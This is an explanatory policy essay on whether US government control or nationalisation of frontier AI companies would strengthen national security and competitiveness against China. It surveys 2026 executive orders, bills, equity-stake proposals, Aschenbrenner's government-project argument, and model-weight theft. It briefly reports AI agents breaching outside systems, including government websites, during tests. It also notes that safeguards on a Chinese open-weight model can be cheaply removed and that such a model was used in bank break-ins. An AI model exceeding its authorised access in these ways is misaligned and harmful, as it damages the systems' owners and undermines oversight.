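# Would State Control of AI Help or Harm National Security and Competitiveness?

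## What state control of AI can mean, and what the two sides claim

State control of AI is any arrangement that gives a government decision rights over how companies build, release or use artificial intelligence. A decision right is the authority to make or veto a particular choice, such as whether a new model goes on sale, which customers get it first, or what a data centre works on next week. In the United States, these choices have mostly belonged to a few frontier AI companies, the private firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026 the federal government began making some of them itself, and politicians on the left and the right proposed that it make many more. Supporters and opponents of state control disagree about whether it would make the country safer and its AI industry stronger against China's.

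Much of the argument depends on the word nationalisation, which strictly means that the government takes ownership of a company or its key assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the word as confusing and focuses on who has custody of a system, who can authorise its release, who gets access and who has the last word on its use. A government can acquire much of this control through contracts, orders, licences or minority stakes while the company stays in private hands. This is usually called soft nationalisation.

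### Degrees of control

At the light end of state control, the company makes every decision and the government only has a right to information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked this way. According to The Cairo Review, it required developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and information about large clusters of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is best known for letting the president make manufacturers fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials. The Biden order instead used the law's power to demand information from industry. President Trump repealed the order. Companies still submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, but only voluntarily.

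Conditions on release go further. The company chooses what to build, but the government decides when the product is released and to whom. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest American case. OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June 2026, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and takes them as evidence that companies now need permission to release their models.

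A government can also decide whom a company serves first, by claiming priority access or directing the company's capacity towards government work. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Those companies agreed to the terms, but if one refused, as Anthropic did in early 2026 over certain military uses, officials could look for ways to compel it. The Cairo Review lists priority orders in the style of the Defense Production Act among the compulsory tools.

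A minority stake makes the government a shareholder, with a claim on part of the company's value and whatever votes its shares carry. Management otherwise keeps control. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. By May 2026 the holding was worth more than $50 billion, Quartz (2026) reported, and Trump said he regretted not asking for more.

A government-led project is a single national effort to build the most advanced AI, in which officials set the goal, divide the work and assign the compute, whoever formally owns the parts. The United States has no such project at the frontier. The closest is the Genesis Mission, an executive order that directs the Department of Energy and the science agencies to adopt AI. Officials met with 24 technology companies about it in December 2025 (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's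 science directives*). The mission coordinates the use of AI in science but does not make companies such as OpenAI and Google pool their researchers.

Full ownership would give the state the right to make every decision, including whom to hire and whether to sell the product at all. Current US legislative proposals contain little about this. A draft bill by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. When TIME asked Trump on 28 September whether he would nationalise the frontier companies, he said no.

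### Ownership and control come apart

A government that owns more of an AI company does not always have more control over it. Suppose one government owns 5% of a company in non-voting shares, while another owns nothing but can stop any release. Under the definition used here, the second government controls AI and the first barely does. If the company finishes a model that the intelligence services believe could break into banks, the first government will share in the profits but has no say in the launch. The second can halt the launch. It can probably also get changes that no law entitles it to demand, because a company waiting for approval has a strong reason to cooperate.

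The silent 5% stake still matters because it changes the owner's incentives. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and noted that a government holding such a stake gains financially when the company grows. A government with both a stake and a release veto would therefore risk its own money each time it used the veto. It might also be more lenient with the companies it partly owns than with their competitors.

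The proposals of 2026 differ mainly on this point. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. How much control that would bring depends more on the voting rights attached to the shares than on the percentage. Trump has shown interest but has not committed himself. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes his answer when TIME asked about taking shares: "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in that company. In June, the Miami Herald reported that nobody had settled how the government would acquire the equity or how much it would take. Fortune (2026) objected that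 buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants public ownership to carry control. His bill would levy a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would cast the votes. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but found support on both sides for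 the broader idea that the public should share in AI profits.

### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May for a stronger draft, over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. The draft included a 90-day review before release, which The Next Web describes as mandatory and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes as voluntary, so it is unclear how much stricter the draft was. Both report that the final order cut the period to 30 days.

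Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies run classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. According to Just Security, the administration had little choice, because a mandatory licence would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one.

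Events soon cast doubt on whether the framework was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which temporarily took them off the public market, and OpenAI's restricted launch followed two weeks later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the think tank is a committed critic of this president and only infers from the timing that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's treatment. But other accounts are consistent with it. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source tells Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company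 that fears the consequences of refusing has given up part of its decision right, even if the order calls the arrangement voluntary.

Outsiders cannot check how far this goes, because the administration declined to publish the detailed framework it finished in early August. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, was still asking in October which models the framework covers. Axios did report that the framework does not restrict open-weight models after their release. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with the hardware can run them.

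A separate accord covers safety practices. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Under deadlines set in December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Because the companies choose and pay the auditors, the accord by itself gives the government hardly any decision rights.

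Congress may create some state controls over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which would write the present informal practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

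The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. The Commerce Secretary could refuse a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a very long time at AI's current pace. Democrats are due to retake Congress in January, which should help all three bills. But Trump told TIME that he opposes AI regulation because it could put companies out of business, and a bill needs either his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

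### The two claims

Supporters of strong control argue that AI is too important to national security to leave to the judgement of private sellers, and that no government would do so. A system that finds software flaws at scale can protect a country's networks or break into another's. One that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage, meaning that rivals could neither resist militarily nor catch up. Supporters say companies, which answer to investors and customers, will spend too little on protecting model weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and the nation bears most of the loss. Companies may also refuse work the armed forces need, or release something dangerous because a competitor is about to. In the supporters' view, only the state has the intelligence services, the legal power to enforce secrecy and the means to pool chips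 and researchers now divided among rival firms. They want it to take charge while there is time to do so properly, rather than improvise a takeover in a crisis.

Opponents argue that the United States is ahead because several companies compete for the same researchers, capital and customers while pursuing different ideas, so one firm's mistake does not set back the whole country. Government direction would replace those separate efforts with a single plan, add clearances and reviews, and let politics decide what gets built. The best researchers can leave. Investors will hesitate to fund a product that officials can withhold, and foreign customers will hesitate to depend on one that Washington can cut off. Chinese open-weight models are available as an alternative, and every lost customer means less money to develop the next American model. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) already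 makes this argument about the June limits on release and export, which it expects to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals in both development and foreign sales. Because the armed forces use the same commercial models, opponents conclude that a weaker industry would eventually weaken the military, so control would fail even by its supporters' standard.

These arguments conflict less directly than they appear to. The case for state control is strongest for protecting model weights and finding out what a model can do, and light measures might achieve much of both. The case against is strongest where the state picks research directions or holds back products at its discretion. Someone could accept most of both cases and favour mandatory testing without a national project.

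### Security and competitiveness are different goals

In this dispute, national security means protection against attack and coercion, especially by rival states. Global competitiveness means a country's ability to build leading AI, use it in its economy and sell it abroad. The two tend to support each other over a decade, because a strong industry helps pay for a strong defence, but they can conflict over a few months.

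The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 shows how security and competitiveness can conflict. If operators of critical systems used the twelve days to find and repair weaknesses, the country became somewhat safer. But OpenAI lost twelve days of open sales, and foreign buyers learned that Washington could hold back an American product. OpenAI said at the time that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE. The growth limits in the SAFE AI Act would make the conflict worse. They might prevent an accident that no company could contain, but they would bind American companies and not Chinese ones.

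Pursuing competitiveness can also harm national security. Selling advanced chips widely helps Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and increases the country's share of the world market. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. If the allegation is correct, these sales helped Nvidia but also strengthened China, the rival that export controls are meant to hold back.

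Some measures avoid the trade-off. Executive Order 14409 also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes, which makes networks safer without delaying anyone's product.

### Supporters and opponents on both left and right

Each side of this argument includes people from both parties. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three efforts in the Senate: a shutdown bill from Kennedy, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and a call from Sanders to ban superintelligence. Kennedy and Hawley are Republicans, and Sanders is well to the left of most Democrats. None of the three efforts had a date for a vote. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, back the SAFE AI Act. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation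 (ARI, 2026), groups including ARI, the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for binding safety standards written by government instead of by companies. Fortune reported that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has warned his peers that those who want to nationalise the frontier companies have the momentum.

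The opposition is just as mixed. Trump rejects regulation in principle, but his administration has gone further than Biden's in deciding when models reach the public. The left-leaning Center for American Progress criticizes this practice, partly because it could distort competition. It warns that a president with unreviewed power over releases could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one he had invested in. The Center would keep the power but limit it, asking Congress to let the executive restrict dangerous models temporarily, under published rules and with court review.

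## The argument that national security needs a government-led AI project

The best-known case for a government-led AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, and about the superintelligence he expected to follow within a few years. The essay on government, *The Project* (2024), predicts that Washington will end up running the effort to build superintelligence and argues that private companies could not do it safely. The argument has four premises:

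1. Superintelligence will decide military power, and a lead of a few months over a rival could be enough to win.
2. Private companies cannot keep their model weights and research secrets from a determined state such as China.
3. Technology as powerful as a weapon of mass destruction needs a public chain of command, which company executives and nonprofit boards cannot provide.
4. Only a government can get competing developers to slow down for safety, or keep the technology from hostile states and terrorists.

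Even if all four premises are true, the government could try to respond by regulating private companies instead of running the project itself. Aschenbrenner therefore adds a claim about speed. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in about a year. During that year, officials would have to make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data while the situation changed every week. He thinks this would be closer to fighting a war than to writing safety standards, and that regulation would suit only a slower technology. Someone who accepts all four premises could still reject the project if they doubt that progress will be this sudden or that regulation would be too slow.

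He expects the cloud providers, the AI companies and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, the core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. He thinks the project might involve literal nationalisation, but it would not have to.

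### Predictions and recommendations

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, because no government that understood superintelligence would leave it to a start-up. Several of his forecasts have dates:

| Date in the essay | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI outperforms people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | Correct for problems with checkable answers |
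| 2026–27 | Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Partly correct: politicians discuss nationalisation, but Trump has said no |
| Late 2026–28 | The companies merge, researchers move to a secure site and Congress appropriates trillions | None of this has happened |
| 2028–29 | An "intelligence explosion", as AI automates AI research | Too early to judge, though AI already speeds up the research |
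| 2030 | Superintelligence | Too early to judge |

So far he has been more accurate about the technology than about Washington. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. In September 2026, companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But that same month Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax", and then settled for a voluntary accord with the companies.

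Aschenbrenner also thought that the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI labs could well set off the project. The spy scandal that broke in November 2026 involved Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed instead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that month and closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres. Officials tightened export controls but left the labs alone. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but Sam Altman still thought a government takeover did not "seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* (2026). Aschenbrenner's window for the project runs to the end of 2028, so his central forecast could still come true.

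Aschenbrenner recommends that the government start a couple of years before the crisis, to give it time to secure the labs and merge them. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, and he would include allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Under his plan, other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves. Private companies would return to civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

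The advice to start early depends heavily on the forecast that a government project will come. If one is certain to come, it makes sense to plan it properly instead of improvising. But if it may never come, the essay needs to show that a project would work better than well-regulated companies, and it spends only a few lines on that comparison.

### Whether a lead of months would be decisive

The essay predicts that superintelligence will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of months could decide a conflict only if the leader's AI pulled far ahead in that time, its armed forces turned that AI into something they could use, and the rival failed to copy it soon enough.

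Recent estimates put the lead at around half a year. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cited a calculation by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The lead is shorter in cyber operations. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China described a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been considered too dangerous for general release five months before.

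One objection to the first premise is that countries gain far more power by spreading a technology through their economies than by inventing it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by using new machinery across many industries. Ding credits a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt general-purpose inventions, a process that took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier will matter little. A secret national project might even weaken the country by keeping the best systems from the firms that would use them.

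Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan update the objection in *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Part of the national security establishment has long held a similar view. The bipartisan National Security Commission on AI concluded in 2021 that the advantage would go to "whoever translates AI developments into applications first", a passage quoted by Sitaraman and Pascal in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024).

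China may be well placed for that contest. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, published a research paper called *Two Loops* in March 2026. The paper argues that cheap open-weight models spread AI through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robotics, and that this use generates real-world data Chinese developers can learn from. American companies could stay ahead on benchmarks without matching this real-world use.

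The reply to Ding is that AI is starting to design its successors, which steam engines and machine tools never did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to AI helping with the research. At double speed, a seven-month lead represents as much progress as fourteen months did before. If the pace doubled again, the same lead would represent more than two years' worth. On this view, the leader's advantage grows even if its lead in months stays the same.

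METR's estimate makes the first premise more plausible than it was in 2024, but does not prove it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central number. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Winning a war involves many open-ended tasks. According to Rhodium Group, AI cannot yet build its successors without human help, though it may be getting close, and nobody knows whether reaching that point would give the front-runner a decisive lead or only a gradual one.

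The premise is strongest for cyber operations, because a model that finds software flaws is useful as soon as it is ready. Five months' warning also gives defenders time to repair their systems before a rival has the same tool. The premise is weakest for weapons that need factories, test ranges and trained crews, since a better design does not make a shipyard build faster. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI and robots will speed up those steps too, but the argument would then depend on another forecast.

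Even a decisive lead would not show that the government should run the labs, because Washington can lengthen the lead in other ways. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes the USCC's latest annual report, which calls China's shortfall in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". In Rhodium Group's model of stricter enforcement, stopping chip smuggling, closing off remote access and withdrawing licences for the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, would double the US advantage in installed compute in 2027 from six times China's total to twelve. By 2030 the advantage would be anywhere from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make.

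### What a rival can steal

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal because a thief can run the finished model immediately, without paying to train it. A country short of chips, however, can run fewer copies.

Research methods are the techniques and experimental results a company uses to train a good model. They exist partly in documents and partly in people's heads. A rival that learns them still has to train its own model, but it can keep using them to train later models.

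A rival can collect a model's outputs (the answers it gives to users) in bulk and train its own model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The imitation is often weaker than the original, but the rival does not need access to the original's weights to make it.

The public evidence is strongest for the copying of model outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers fraudulently harvesting answers from American models, and conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this. The committees want to hurt Chinese AI companies in the American market, so they have a reason to emphasise copying over Chinese skill. China also buys some of what it needs. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) summarises another investigation the select committee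 published that month, which describes legal purchases alongside smuggling and fraud.

The evidence that China has stolen model weights comes mostly from anonymous sources. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works with AI insiders and national security agencies, spent a year studying how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), says that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work. The Harrises also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to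 Chinese firms, but these cases do not show that anyone took the weights of a frontier model.

The copying of outputs is some evidence against the claim about weights, because Chinese companies would have little reason to harvest millions of answers from a model they already had. But a spy agency might steal weights and keep them from its own country's companies, either to protect its source or because it wants the model for hacking.

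RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, has the most widely used scale for judging the danger. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and many disloyal employees.
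- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops most of those states' top-priority operations.

Aschenbrenner's second premise is about level 5, because he expects stealing superintelligence to become the Chinese security ministry's top priority. Nevo and colleagues at RAND thought in 2024 that companies could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. Their work therefore supports the premise, at least for companies acting alone.

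Only a state can provide some of this help. Intelligence agencies spy on foreign services, so they can warn a company when one has targeted its employees or suppliers. Officials can vet staff against classified records, prosecute spies, threaten retaliation and defend a data centre against physical attack. Aschenbrenner would also have researchers constantly monitored, make them work in rooms built for handling secrets and limit their freedom to leave.

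A state can provide all of this to a company it does not own. Lockheed Martin, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model, is a private business that builds secret aircraft with cleared staff and under government inspection. Security rules would also address an incentive problem. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that, as far as he could guess, companies expect little more than a light penalty for bad security, while a company that paid for good security might fall behind its competitors. A rule that binds every frontier company removes most of that disadvantage against domestic competitors.

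Vetting researchers would be difficult under either arrangement. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and they consider people with family ties to China a security risk. The United States could lose many good researchers if it excluded everyone with such ties. In *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, Magnier (2026) covered a June congressional hearing at which some witnesses described decades of technology theft and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

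### Whether one project would be safer than several

A government could go further and merge the companies, leaving spies a single target. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that a merger would leave fewer security systems to fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It also accepts that one project would have more money and closer government help than any single company. But it argues that a national project would attract stronger attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. If the project grew very large, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

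Suppose five companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights to China in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 41%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below that, which seems easy to achieve. But if the government made all five companies improve their security and each company's risk fell to 5%, the combined risk would drop to about 23%. A single project would then have to stay below 23% while attracting China's best spies. The real probabilities are unknown, and thefts are unlikely to be independent, since one flaw in shared software could expose all five companies. Supporters of a single project usually compare it with today's labs, but the proper comparison is with several well-protected companies.

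Forethought adds that merging might do more to stop weak thieves than strong ones. A criminal group or a small state may give up when defences improve. China has the skill to keep trying, and a national project would give it a stronger motive. A merger could therefore limit how many actors obtain dangerous AI while doing little for the American lead over China, which is what Aschenbrenner most wants it to protect.

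Merging the companies would also not change their supply chain. American data centres depend on Chinese components, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Harris and Harris warn that if a national project used today's parts, China could spy on or sabotage the data centres the project was meant to protect. They support moving production to the United States but expect it to take years.

Changing a company's owner also doesn't protect its outputs, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers. A government project could prevent copying by never selling access, but it would lose the revenue and economic use that competitiveness depends on. If it sold access, it would need the same measures as a private company, such as detecting suspicious accounts and punishing the firms behind them. A bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act takes this approach. The Institute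 for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published *Scaling Securely*, has assessed the bill and a White House memo on the subject and concludes that both leave gaps.

### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner's third premise is that an elected government should control superintelligence. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control the armed forces, and he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon, at least at first. He thinks a chief executive who commanded it might be able to overthrow the government. He does not trust the special structures that AI companies set up to restrain their executives, because they "collapsed the first time they were tested". He appears to mean OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The checks on government, such as courts, elections and officers who refuse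 illegal orders, have a record of hundreds of years.

He compares AI to nuclear weapons. Private companies make parts for American warheads, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. The comparison works for a system built to fight wars, but less well for a general-purpose model, because the same model that could plan a cyberattack also writes software for banks and answers students' questions. Allowing only the government to possess such a model would remove an entire industry from the market, while requiring government authorisation for certain uses would be a much narrower restriction.

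Washington already has part of this authority. The government owned no shares in Anthropic, but its June export controls kept two of the company's models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). As Rasser's title suggests, however, officials still lack good options between shutting a system down and leaving it alone.

Government power over model releases does not cover how companies use models internally. According to IAPS, frontier developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public gets them. If AI-accelerated research produces a sudden jump in capability, it will happen inside the companies, and an executive who wanted to misuse the model would not need to release it. Harris and Harris complained in 2025 that the government did not know what the labs were doing, and that China might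 at times know more. Placing government evaluators in the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would do, would address this directly. Requiring developers to report on internal use would be a milder measure.

A single project might weaken the chain of command in one respect. Forethought points out that competing companies employ experts who can recognise a rival's misconduct and have a reason to expose it. If these experts all worked for one project, fewer independent people could detect that someone had secretly built a model to serve a faction or a foreign state. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but a later government could remove them more easily than recreate competing firms. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good by concentrating power too much.

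Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist arguing from the left, reaches the opposite conclusion. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and says control of it is a "sovereignty question". He points to a draft bill promoted by Anthropic. As he reads it, regulators could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. He objects to a private company proposing how much harm the public should tolerate. In an earlier Forever Wars column, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argues that only the state has power to match the industry's, and that the industry is trying to make the state depend on it.

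Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without payment, using the Defense Production Act as leverage. The Act is poorly suited to this because Congress let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscating them under a defence law could hand the whole technology to the security state.

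Ackerman and Aschenbrenner argue well for public authority over the most dangerous uses of AI and for the government's right to inspect the labs. Their argument gives much weaker support for public ownership of research.

### Slowing down and stopping the spread

The fourth premise begins with a problem of competition. Every company might prefer that all of them take three extra months to test a dangerous model, but a company that waits alone could lose customers to one that does not. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he doubts that competing labs would manage it. Antitrust law is another obstacle to companies agreeing to wait, because it limits what competitors may agree about their output.

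In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. Companies can evidently start a slowdown by themselves, but it is less clear whether they can sustain one, because either company can restart when it likes and no law requires the others to join.

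In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute's own recommendations include working out guidelines with China and preparing ways to verify that each side follows them. Only governments can negotiate such an agreement, but they can do so while the labs stay private, much as they negotiate limits on pollution from factories they do not own.

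A government project would end competition between American companies but not with China, so some pressure to race would remain. Forethought notes that regulation could also reduce competition between the companies, and that they sometimes compete to look safer. Pausing at the critical moment might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if it had a comfortable lead.

Keeping AI from hostile states and terrorists has become harder since 2024. Aschenbrenner accepted that developers would publish the weights of some models, but expected these to trail the frontier by a couple of years. In cyber operations the gap is about five months. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee report that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of compute. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks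 and other financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

An American project could keep its own weights secret, but it could not recall these models or stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would eventually use superintelligence to enforce non-proliferation, which assumes that the country develops it first and by a wide margin. Until then, secrecy at home mainly delays the spread of the most advanced capabilities. Defenders can use the delay to fix their systems, but they need access to the advanced models to do it.

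### Alternatives to a single project

The USCC came closest to making Aschenbrenner's idea official policy. In November 2024 it put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations to Congress, MeriTalk reported. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed more modest means than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. It recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have remained private, and top priority for AI supplies in defence orders.

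The commission has since concentrated on other measures. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommended tracking technology in advanced chips, a system that would let China rent but not buy the best exportable chips, and a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. One item on competition in advanced technology is classified, so outsiders cannot know whether it concerns AGI. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the 30 recommendations from November 2026, describes proposed independent security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. These measures use trade and procurement rules and leave American companies to build the models.

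Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, want the government to build its own AI alongside private industry, without taking over private AI. They propose publicly owned data centres, public data for training, government-built models and a large technical staff. They would also regulate private AI somewhat like a public utility, to prevent a few firms from abusing their market power. They reject the idea that national security requires protecting a few large companies from regulation, and see dependence on those companies as a danger in itself.

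Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, Sitaraman and Pascal's would give the government its own engineers and machines, so it could judge what companies tell it, run secret work itself and keep operating if a supplier refused a contract. They blame decades of contracting out for expensive work of uneven quality and for failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website. But their plan would not secure the private labs, where the best models would probably still be. A public lab would also cost a great deal to keep at the frontier, and it would be less useful to the armed forces if it were well behind. The plan looks sound as a way to give the state expertise and some independence, but it is less convincing as a replacement for the leading companies.

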